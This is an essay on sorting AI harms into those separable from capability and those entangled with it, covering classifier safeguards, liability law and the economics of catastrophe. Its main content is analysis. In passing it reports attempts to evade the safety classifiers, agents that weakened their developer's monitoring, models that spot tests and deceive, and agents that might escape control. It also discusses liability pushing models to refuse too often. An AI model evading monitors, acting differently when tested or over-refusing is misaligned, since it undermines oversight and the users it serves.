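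### Two versions of one model

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published at the launch in June 2026, describes one underlying model sold under two names. Fable is for everyone, while Mythos has some safeguards lifted and is for selected users. They differ mostly in the classifiers that check Fable's conversations for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or for attempts to copy the model. When a classifier detects one, an older and weaker Claude model answers instead, and the user is told.

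In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on hacking tasks, and they interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions. Moonshot removed security material from Kimi's training, which cut the model's success at exploiting flaws by about a tenth. So a filter around the model seems to separate hacking from ordinary work far better than anyone has managed by changing the model itself. But the testers in the Fable experiment didn't try to evade the classifiers, as a real attacker would. In separate tests, outside experts spent over 1,000 hours without finding a general way round them, though Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such a method completely.

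The 5% figure is also an average over all users. If 2% of customers were biologists and the classifiers interrupted all their sessions, the average would rise by only two percentage points. Something close to this happened at launch, when Fable passed almost every biology question to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that an August update cut these interruptions by about 85%, mostly for everyday questions such as what a blood test means. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and the company said Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

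A better classifier may not help those researchers much. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on snake-venom components that make blood pressure crash, and a request about such a compound could look the same from a chemist or a poisoner. The company has to find out who is asking if it is to serve the chemist. Organisations in biomedical research and security could apply for Mythos through verification programmes by November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

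Enforcing these limits also reduces privacy. Anthropic keeps all business traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. These records provide some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say a model lacks. They expected that judging an account from hundreds of requests would be much easier than judging each request as it arrives. But a law firm or hospital may not want an AI company to hold its conversations for a month.

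### Checks at a later step

Some harms require an attack to pass through a point where someone else can stop it. Email is the most familiar example. Scanners look for suspicious attachments and links whether a person or a model wrote the message, and ordinary users lose only the occasional genuine email to the spam folder.

For biological weapons, the equivalent place could be a company that makes DNA to order. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that information about pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing the organism safely and spreading it. The point about information is weaker now, because Anthropic says that Fable could give a malicious user significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. But a person with excellent instructions still needs the materials, and a DNA company can check what a customer has ordered without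 knowing whether an AI helped to design it.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), by the same two writers and also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists better screening of DNA orders and tracking access to dangerous materials among the steps governments could take now. Patients and students would not notice the screening. A laboratory might wait longer for an order or have to explain its purpose, but that is a small loss compared with being unable to ask an AI about virology. Screening also has gaps, since a list of known dangerous sequences may not cover a new one, and checks work only if suppliers carry them out.

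Hacking has no comparable step. An attacker who has a working exploit and an internet connection doesn't need to order anything.

### Stronger defences among likely victims

The remaining option is to leave the attacker's tools alone and make the attack fail. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as highly severe. According to OpenAI, Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after it received the reports. Firefox users had to install an update to get the safer browser, but they did not need access to the model.

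Kapoor and Narayanan think history favours this approach. For years, programs that automatically search software for flaws have worked on a scale no human could match. Although anyone could download them, they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet had a bad period when teenagers could bring down major websites, and they don't expect the change to AI to be smooth either.

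Defenders may not be able to patch fast enough this time. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. If attackers get a similar model, an organisation that installs updates once a month will be exposed for most of that month. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as badly defended. Some public bodies have started to find and fix flaws in their systems. The government of Alberta, in Canada, has used Claude to do this since 2025, according to a notice in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

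Defences of this kind don't restrict the model's users, but they shift the burden to people who may never have used it. The hospital pays for the engineer, and everyone has to learn that a realistic video may be fake. Narayanan and Kapoor count the latter among the large burdens that such defences place on society. Persuasion is even harder to defend against, because listeners can't be updated as software can, and warning people in advance made no detectable difference in *Just the Facts*.

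### Downloads, theft and mistaken identity

Vetting and classifiers work only while the model stays on the developer's computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without either. A thief who copied Fable's parameters would also have Mythos, since the two are the same model. Competitors can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training their own model on its answers. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to do this.

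Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If so, restricting access mainly gives people time to make repairs. How much that time helps depends on the harm. Mozilla can fix a browser in weeks, but a country can't build vaccine factories that quickly.

When few users are dishonest, even a good filter refuses many honest people. In a hypothetical example, a service receives a million security requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would stop 99 malicious requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them reduces the loss to honest users. Vetting users can still give dishonest people access to the strongest version. If 99.9% of 10,000 approved users are honest, the other ten have that access,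 as does any criminal who takes over an honest user's account.

A limit meant for some users can also block everyone if the company can't check who its users are. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often.

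### When there is no user to vet

The OpenAI agents that weakened the company's own monitoring were following routine instructions, so checking the identity of whoever gave those instructions would not have stopped them. *AI as Normal Technology* recognises that misalignment, in which a system acts against the intent of its developer or user, involves no ill-intentioned person, but argues that the main protection still lies outside the model. Secure software makes a bank harder for both criminals and runaway agents to break into. Organisations also try out new systems on minor tasks first, and they would never give a more important job to a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to hurry.

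That argument is convincing for faults that show up early, but weaker for a system that behaves well in trials and badly later. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. They may be right, but engineers would then have to examine and correct the model, so safety would partly depend on the model itself. OpenAI seems to agree, since it vets the customers of GPT-6 Cyber but also trained the model to stay within the limits those customers set.

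### Telling civilian from military AI

Governments face the same difficulty when they try to limit one another's weapons. In a 2023 study of 24 weapons technologies, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that two features affect whether states can agree on limits. They are distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When a technology is hard to distinguish, states need closer inspection to catch cheating, but if it is also highly integrated, inspectors will see many other secrets.

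| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few technical obstacles to treaties | Warships and aircraft: treaties with little or limited inspection |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites: talks failed |

A technology can move between these groups. In the early 1960s American analysts struggled to tell Soviet missiles from space rockets because both used the same boosters and launch sites. Later the Soviet Union put its missiles in underground silos while its space rockets grew larger, and agreement became easier. Satellites moved in the opposite direction, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it.

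AI does badly on both measures. In the case of Fable and Mythos, an inspector who had the model's parameters couldn't tell whether the owner meant to repair networks or attack them. The same model may also write a bank's software and help an army plan its supplies, so a close inspection would expose both uses. Vaynman and Volpe expect international controls on military AI to fail because of these problems.

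The computers used for training are a more promising target for limits. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the two measures to large clusters of AI chips, which use a lot of power and are hard to hide. An agreement could require states to declare any training run above a certain size. But one cluster may serve businesses, scientists and intelligence agencies, and records detailed enough to prove compliance could also reveal how fast a country can build new models. Daley adds that better analysis makes this worse, because software that finds a forbidden run can also extract more secrets from the records. Models could still become more dangerous under a limit on computing power, since more efficient training can produce a more capable model from a run of the permitted size.

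An AI company can monitor use more easily than an arms inspector can, because it can read a month of a customer's requests, and customers who object can go elsewhere. A government is unlikely to give a rival state that kind of access to its military systems. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might instead agree on how they may use such technology and watch for the effects, without trying to control who has it. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage is done. At that point a bank can still refund the victims of a phishing campaign, but nobody can recall a virus that has spread.

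## How does the sorting change the cost of preventing a catastrophe?

When a risk of catastrophe is a separable by-product, preventing it costs only as much as the fix, which can be worth buying even if nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is. When the risk comes with the capability, preventing it also means giving up benefits, and the right amount to give up depends on probabilities that experts can't measure well. Economists worked out much of the theory for climate change, where they could assume that the risk was a separable by-product.

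### Why a small chance of ruin can decide the answer

Earthquake sizes have what statisticians call a fat tail, meaning that extreme values become rarer only slowly as they get more extreme. Women's heights vary much less. Most women are within a few inches of the average, and none is 20 feet tall. The earthquake that shook Japan in March 2011 was six times larger than any measured there before, and Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* compares it to a 20-foot woman.

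In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that climate damage may have a fat tail, which could outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. He illustrated the point in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) with two curves for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both curves give the same chances of moderate warming.

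| Warming of at least | Chance with a fat tail | Chance with a thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 7 in 10 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 3 in 10 billion |

With the fat tail, twice as much warming is about eight times less likely. With the thin tail, 6°C of warming is 25 times less likely than 3°C, and 12°C is nearly 70 million times less likely than 6°C. Scientists can't easily tell which curve is right, because nobody has observed warming on that scale.

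The difference matters because a cost-benefit analysis calculates the expected loss by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results. If each step up a scale of disasters is ten times as damaging but a hundred times less likely, it adds only a tenth as much to the expected loss as the step before, and the rarest disasters hardly count. If each step is only eight times less likely, it adds more than the one before, and the worst cases dominate the total.

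Weitzman thought that ignorance produces fat tails. An analyst who uses a bell curve has to estimate its width from limited data. Allowing for the chance that the true curve is wider makes extreme outcomes much more likely, and no finite amount of data removes this effect completely. People also value each unit of consumption more as they get closer to having nothing. In what he called the dismal theorem, Weitzman combined these two facts to show that the value of having a little more to consume in the future grows without limit as the analyst allows for worse and worse outcomes.

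An analyst can stop this growth by assuming that consumption never falls below some minimum. Weitzman derived the minimum from how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. If a life is worth 100 years of consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption. But this analysis concerns the death of a civilisation, which might be worth ten times as much per person, and the minimum would then be 0.1%. The result can depend on which minimum the analyst chooses, and nobody knows the right one.

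Weitzman's 2009 list of possible catastrophes besides climate change included "runaway computer systems", though he thought climate change more worrying. His test was whether we know anything that limits the damage. We do for asteroids, because astronomers know a lot about their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth. By the same test, the fat-tail argument applies to only some AI harms. It applies to an engineered virus or an agent that has escaped human control, because nobody can state a confident limit on the damage, but not to a wrong answer about a film title, which can do only limited damage.

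### Nordhaus's objection

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem depends on strong assumptions. He imagines a killer asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. On Weitzman's assumptions about how people value consumption, we should pay that much however small the chance of a collision, even if it is one in a number with a million zeros. Real societies don't behave this way. Chicago Policy Review reports that the United States was spending $4 million a year on tracking asteroids, when the yearly chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs was about 1 in 100 million.

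Nordhaus also used falls in output across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to estimate how fat the tail of economic disasters has been. Severe falls were common, but the very worst were too rare to produce the dismal result unless people are far more averse to risk than economists normally find. This evidence is limited because a collapsing country can get food and money from its neighbours, which would be impossible if the whole world collapsed.

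In his 2011 reply, Weitzman called infinity a "side show". Capping the damage makes the answer finite, but it may still be enormous, and it depends on the cap. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, agreed that tail events need careful analysis and found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. The two economists disagree more about how often extreme outcomes should decide the answer than about whether those outcomes matter.

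Nordhaus also points out that the dismal theorem describes a danger but includes no policies for reducing it, which bears directly on the sorting of AI harms. If nothing could deflect an asteroid, the size of the loss would make no difference to what anyone should do. To decide on a policy, one has to know how much it would reduce the expected loss and what people would have to give up for it.

### What climate policy could take for granted

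Nordhaus describes traditional climate policy as weighing the cost of cutting emissions against the damage the cuts avoid. The value of electricity hardly enters the calculation, because people keep it either way. Weitzman wanted deeper cuts than most analysts did, but he too compared them to buying insurance, which people do without giving up what they insure.

An invented example shows how much depends on this. A technology brings benefits worth 100, and its expected loss is 200.

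1. If people use the technology as it is, the net result is 100 − 200 = −100. Giving it up leaves them at zero, which is better.
2. If the risk is separable and a fix costing 3 removes all of it, the net gain is 100 − 3 = 97.
3. If the risk is entangled, people can reduce it only by using the technology less. Let *a* be the level of use, from 0 for none to 1 for full use. If benefit and risk shrink in step, the net result is 100*a* − 200*a* = −100*a*. This is a loss at every level above zero, so the best choice is to stop.
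4. The risk may instead shrink faster than the benefit, for example because people give up the most dangerous uses first. Suppose the expected loss is 200*a*², so the net result is 100*a* − 200*a*². A small increase in use adds benefit at a rate of 100 and expected loss at a rate of 400*a*. These are equal when *a* is a quarter. The benefit is then 25 and the expected loss is 200 × 1/16 = 12.5, which leaves a net gain of 12.5.

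The expected loss of 200 may be badly wrong if the tail is fat. The next table repeats the calculation with losses ten times smaller and ten times larger.

| Expected loss at full use | Separable, with a fix for 3 | Entangled, shrinking in step | Entangled, shrinking with *a*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Full use, gain 97 | Full use, gain 80 | Full use, gain 80 |
| 200 | Full use, gain 97 | Stop, gain 0 | A quarter, gain 12.5 |
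| 2,000 | Full use, gain 97 | Stop, gain 0 | A fortieth, gain 1.25 |

Weitzman and Nordhaus could disagree a hundredfold about the danger and still recommend the same thing if there is a complete fix, but without one, the same disagreement could lead one to recommend using a technology freely and the other to recommend almost banning it.

Most real fixes are partial. If a fix removed 90% of the expected loss of 200 at a removal cost of 20% of the benefit of 100, the net gain would be 80 − 20 = 60. A fix that cut the expected loss by only 10%, about as much as Moonshot cut Kimi's success at exploiting flaws, would leave it at 180. The expected loss from full use would then still exceed the benefit, even if the removal cost were zero.

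### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones models the entangled case in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it also carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Society can only choose how long to use it.

Jones compares the gain from growth with the risk using the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American this value is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year. A 1% annual risk therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, less than the 10% gained from growth, so it is worth continuing. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer. Once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the risk costs as much as growth adds, and society should stop. If the risk were 2% a year, it would cost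 12% from the start, and society should never begin.

How soon society should stop using the AI depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Society should use the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, and the value of life rises much faster with income. Society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. Jones admits that the yearly risks are "completely made up", but the two results differ only because of the curvature.

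In a second model, society either adopts AI and faces a one-time extinction risk, or continues with 2% growth. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little more risk than fast growth does, because wellbeing has an upper limit. Longer lives justify much more risk. Cutting the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and Jones points out that this benefit and the risk are both measured in years of life. The benefit therefore doesn't lose its value as people get richer.

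Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, it lowers that risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because there is more to lose. If AI halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because many future generations would also live longer.

These high figures rest on some generous assumptions. The model assumes that death rates never improve without AI, although medicine has other ways to advance. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. Finally, the model treats AI's benefits as inseparable. If a narrow system for designing drugs could provide most of the extra years of life, those years would be a reason to build that system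 rather than a more dangerous general one.

### Paying to make AI safer

Jones acknowledges that the first paper leaves out safety research. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) assumes that AI will go ahead and that spending can remove part of the danger. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person (about $85,000). If the danger comes within 10 to 20 years, spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate, depending on how well the spending works.

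In the main version of the model, the extinction risk is 1% over ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. Each full year's worth of output spent halves what remains of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which by the model's formula would reduce the risk to about 0.67%. When Jones varied the assumptions at random, the best amount averaged over 8% of output, and in most cases it was at least 1%, even with no value placed on future generations. Shulman and Thornley also conclude in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

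The removable share of the risk in effect measures how separable the harms are from capability. Nobody has measured this share, so Jones sets it at half in the main version and tries everything from none to all. If it were zero, the best amount to spend on prevention would also be zero, no matter how large the danger. Society would then face the first paper's choice between taking the risk and giving up the growth.

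### Separability can change with research

Producing energy without emitting carbon was once much harder than it is now. According to *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, solar panels cost about 400 times more in 1975, and wind turbines and batteries were primitive. In the invented example, a fix that costs 3 today would have cost 1,200 at that ratio, so cutting use to a quarter would have been better. The fix becomes the better choice once its price falls below 87.5, because full use then yields a net gain above the 12.5 from cutting use to a quarter.

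A law can help bring about such a fix. In *Is Climate Change an Externality?*, Condon gives the example of the catalytic converter, which cleans a car's exhaust. Before it existed, cutting the pollution seemed expensive enough to bankrupt the car industry. The converter made the cost manageable, and Condon says manufacturers invented it only because the law threatened to shut them down.

Research on separating AI's dangers from its benefits could therefore be valuable even if it will probably fail. Suppose the figures in the example are yearly and people are using the technology at a quarter of its full level. Finding the fix would raise the net gain from 12.5 to 97 a year. A research programme with a 10% chance of finding it would be worth about 8.5 a year on average once it was finished.

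Success with solar panels and exhausts doesn't show that every danger has an available fix. Engineers already knew other ways to generate electricity, and the problem was mainly price. For hacking or long-term planning, nobody has yet shown that a model can keep the useful ability without the dangerous one at any price. Jones suggests that delaying the use of AI may be best while research can still lower the risk, but that at some point further reductions may not be possible.

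### Was carbon ever a simple by-product?

Condon discusses *Free Gifts*, in which the political theorist Alyssa Battistoni rejects the view that climate change is a small defect in an economy that otherwise works well, a view the word "externality" can suggest. Economists first treated externalities as rare exceptions, but after the Second World War pollution seemed to be everywhere. Battistoni argues that market outcomes always reflect unequal power, so nobody can assume they would be the best ones even after a tax corrected the price of carbon. Condon adds that large companies not only act in markets but also control them, partly by deciding which technologies get built.

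Condon prefers to describe climate change as "a substitution problem, not an externalities problem". Power stations, cars, heating and industry were built around fossil fuels, and all of these need replacing. A single payment of 3 for a fix represents this poorly, because the replacement takes decades and, until it is complete, much of the carbon remains tied to services people rely on.

This critique makes climate change look more like AI than the example of the kettle and the wind farm does. A harm that is separable in principle can still be very expensive to remove once an economy has grown up around it. That is a reason to act early on AI, before hospitals, banks and governments reorganize their work around systems that would be expensive to replace.

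### The costs of sorting wrongly

Treating an entangled risk as separable, or a separable one as entangled, is expensive in the invented example with an expected loss of 200*a*².

Suppose a company believes in a fix that doesn't work. It pays 3 and uses the technology fully, for a net result of 100 − 3 − 200 = −103. Limiting the technology to a quarter of full use would have brought 12.5, so the mistake costs 115.5. If a regulator overlooks a fix that works and limits use to a quarter, society gets 12.5 instead of 97, a loss of 84.5.

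A fatter tail changes the balance between the two mistakes. With an expected loss of 2,000, trusting a useless fix loses about 1,904, while overlooking a good one loses about 96. Overlooking a good fix can never lose more than the 97 that the technology would have brought, but the loss from trusting a useless one has no such limit. Weitzman makes a similar point about a homeowner with two equally credible advisers, one who recommends full fire insurance and one who says it is unnecessary. Tossing a coin would be foolish, because an uninsured fire would cost far more than an unneeded premium.

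This affects how confident one should be in a fix before relying on it. If *p* is the chance that the fix doesn't work at all, full use has an average value of 97 − 200*p*, which beats the cautious choice as long as *p* is below about 42%. With an expected loss of 2,000, *p* has to be below 5%. A safety method that has passed one set of non-adversarial tests might meet the 42% threshold but probably not the 5% one.

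Whether people can correct the mistake also matters. Weitzman cites estimates that if all emissions stopped, about 70% of the extra carbon dioxide would still be in the air after a century, so waiting to see how bad the warming gets is a poor plan. If a model runs on a company's own servers, the company can withdraw it within hours, but it can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A regulator can usually lift a limit that turns out to be unnecessary, but can't recover the benefits lost in the meantime.

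The asymmetry has limits. Weitzman asked whether his principle would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally, and Nordhaus's asteroid example illustrates the problem. Anyone can imagine a tiny chance of disaster from almost any new technology, so the argument for caution needs some evidence that the danger is real. Caution may also mean giving up much more than a fixed benefit of 97. If advanced AI could halve the death rate, as in Jones's most favourable case, then wrongly treating its risks as inseparable would also lead to the deaths of people its treatments would have saved.

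## Which policy tools suit which kind of harm?

A government can order a company to fix a harm only if somebody knows how to fix it. If the harm is a separable by-product, the government can tax it, limit it or make companies disclose it, and expect the service to continue. Controlling a capability-entangled risk requires influencing how much of the activity takes place, who may do it and who pays when it goes wrong, mainly through licences, limits on scale, liability and pauses. The laws in force in 2026 follow this division only roughly.

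### Taxes, standards and disclosure

A tax works well for a harm that somebody can measure. A data centre that uses 1 TWh of gas power a year emits 403,000 to 513,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. If we again assume that clean power would cost it $30 million a year more, a tax of $100 a tonne would cost it $40 million to $51 million, so it would switch. At $40 a tonne it would owe $16 million to $21 million, so it would keep burning gas. The regulator doesn't have to know which fix is cheapest, because the company has a reason to find out. The European Union's carbon market works similarly, since power stations there must hand over a permit for each tonne they emit.

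A fixed limit is better than a tax for pollution that collects in one place. People who live beside xAI's turbines in Memphis gain little if the company pays a tax and keeps emitting nitrogen oxides, so the county regulates the turbines through an air permit.

A government can require testing for bias. Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer who screens applicants with an automated tool must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by sex and race, and must publish a summary. The law sets no pass mark, so it relies on bad publicity and older laws against discrimination. Testing is still a sensible requirement, because a vendor that finds bias can often correct it.

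Disclosure is the mildest tool. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models' energy consumption. *Annex XI* (2024) of the Act lets a provider that doesn't know the figure estimate it from the computing resources used. The annex also covers methods of detecting bias in the training data.

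However, the energy figure measures the wrong thing because it doesn't show whether the electricity was clean. The Bundesnetzagentur adds that the European Commission has requested energy efficiency standards but nobody has delivered them yet.

### Taking care and doing less

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguished two ways of preventing accidents. Drivers can take more care, for instance by slowing down, or they can drive less. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* points out that factories can likewise fit filters or produce less.

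The law can encourage either or both. Under a negligence rule, people who cause an accident pay only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay even if they were careful.

Suppose each trip by a van driver causes pedestrians an average of $10 in harm. Driving carefully costs the driver $3 in lost time and reduces the harm to $4. The driver is considering four trips, some more valuable than others.

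| Trip | Worth to the driver | Driver's cost under negligence | Driver's cost under strict liability | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20 | $3 | $7 | $13 |
| Second | $12 | $3 | $7 | $5 |
| Third | $6 | $3 | $7 | −$1 |
| Fourth | $4 | $3 | $7 | −$3 |

The driver takes care under both rules, because a careless trip would cost $10 in damages. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing for the remaining $4 of harm, so the driver makes all four trips. Under strict liability, the driver makes only the first two, and society gains $18 instead of $14.

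If careful driving removed all the harm, the driver would pay $3 a trip under either rule and make the same four trips. So when courts can recognise reasonable care, the choice of rule matters only for the risk that remains despite that care. For AI, most of that risk is entangled with capability.

Shavell extended the argument to businesses. Under a negligence rule, a careful taxi firm isn't liable for pedestrians' losses, so its fares leave them out and passengers take too many rides. An AI company could underprice a model in the same way if the remaining danger fell on strangers. When the victims are customers who understand the risk, they count it as part of the price, and the choice of rule matters less.

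Victims can also prevent accidents. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the harm and on how careful each side was can lead both sides to choose the right amount of activity, because each side would do so only if it bore the whole loss. If AI companies paid for every break-in, a hospital might still have to install updates to qualify for compensation, but it would have less reason to ask whether an old system needs to be online.

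### What American courts ask

American courts impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, quotes the two main conditions from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law. The activity must create a highly significant risk "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors" and must not be in common use. Blasting is the standard example. A contractor can clear the area and measure the charge, but rock may still fly because the explosion is meant to break rock.

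The condition about reasonable care is close to a test for entanglement. The condition about common use is unrelated to entanglement, and Shavell thinks it is a mistake. He found no other country that restricts strict liability in this way. American courts have treated running a dam, spraying pesticides and displaying fireworks as common activities, which protected the people responsible from strict liability.

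The condition could matter a great deal for AI. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects models with highly dangerous abilities to spread to more developers. Building such models would then be harder to call uncommon, so courts would be less likely to impose strict liability just as more companies were taking the risk. Courts have also generally refused to apply strict liability to sellers of dangerous items, such as guns, that someone else misuses.

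When a product causes harm, many courts ask whether it could have been designed more safely. According to *Alternative approaches to alternative design* (Purvis, 2014), the *Restatement* requires the victim to prove that a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk. In effect, the victim has to show that the harm was at least partly separable. A car maker would pay for harm caused by a brake that a better design would have made safer, but not for harm that comes only from cars being fast.

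If a hacker used a company's hosted model, the victim might point to classifiers like those around Claude Fable as the alternative design. If the hacker had downloaded an open-weight model, the victim would need to point to a way to remove hacking skill from the model itself. Moonshot tried this with Kimi, but most of the skill remained.

Courts haven't settled whether AI models are products. Ramakrishnan reports that a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in 2025. But product liability covers only things a company sells or distributes, so it wouldn't apply to a stolen model or one that escaped from the developer's computers.

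### Liability or a tax

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that a tax suits carbon but liability suits advanced AI. Economists can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Nobody knows how much risk one AI training run adds, so a government couldn't set a sensible tax rate, but victims could often trace a harm to a particular system and its developer.

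Strict liability also spares the government from first sorting removable harms from those that come with capability. If a cheap fix exists, the developer will adopt it to avoid paying damages. If none exists, the developer can search for one, delay the release, or release anyway and pay for the harm. Weil points out that a negligence rule gives companies no such reason to search, because it requires only well-established precautions.

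Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* contrasts AI with guns. Nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers are working on safeguards against misuse. For hacking, this contrast holds only while a model stays on the developer's servers, since a capable model that anyone can download is more like a gun.

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models cause, although they collect only part of the benefit. A model that tells a worried parent the safe dose of a common medicine may also inform someone planning an overdose. A company that must pay for every overdose but earns almost nothing from each reassured parent will make its model refuse too often. Shavell and Weil would subsidise developers for the benefits they don't collect. Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidised company would save money by refusing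 to answer that particular question. This is a serious problem for entangled risks, because the same answer brings both the benefit and the harm.

The two law professors also disagree about whether negligence law can apply to the decision to release a model. Weil compares releasing a model with driving, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth the danger. Ramakrishnan answers that courts can find an activity negligent if nobody can do it with acceptable safety, and cites a Pennsylvania ruling about selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. If that is right, ordinary negligence law covers more of the entangled risk than it does in Shavell's model, though a jury would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

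### Losses that nobody can pay

The threat of damages deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. In an example from Ramakrishnan, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, while the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. The more profitable release adds $40 billion to the expected harm. Under strict liability, a disaster would bankrupt the company either way, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under a negligence rule, it has some reason to do so, because extra care might persuade a jury that it owes nothing.

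Weil would use punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victims' losses, to charge companies for near misses. Suppose an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each victim would also receive $20 million in punitive damages.

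That is 200 times the victims' actual losses. Weil acknowledges that judges are reluctant to approve such high multiples, and that courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The 0.2% would also be very hard to estimate. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar guesses, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed.

The method also needs enough near misses. If the most a company could pay is $10 billion and there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could in principle charge for a harm of up to $10 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be $100 billion. An agent that behaved well until it could escape control might produce no near misses.

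In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that the rest of the industry should pay whatever the responsible company can't. If a company caused $500 billion of damage and could pay $100 billion, its competitors would owe the other $400 billion between them. Each would pay according to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Companies would then have a reason to watch one another and share safety tools.

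A company might take more risks if it knew that others would cover part of the cost. Friedman's main answer is to make it pay everything it has before the others contribute. The formula also relies on computing power and revenue, which measure scale better than danger, so a company that made a large model much safer might owe almost as much as before. Pooling is also limited by how much the industry can pay. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which might exhaust the whole industry, and nobody can collect damages after human extinction.

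### Proving the case

Smaller harms can be hard to prove in court. After a cyberattack, the evidence may show only that the attacker might have needed a certain model. Under a negligence rule, the victim must also show what the developer did wrong, which may require an expensive search through the developer's internal records. Ramakrishnan would let juries infer that the developer was careless when a model does something that would clearly be a crime or serious wrongdoing if a person did it.

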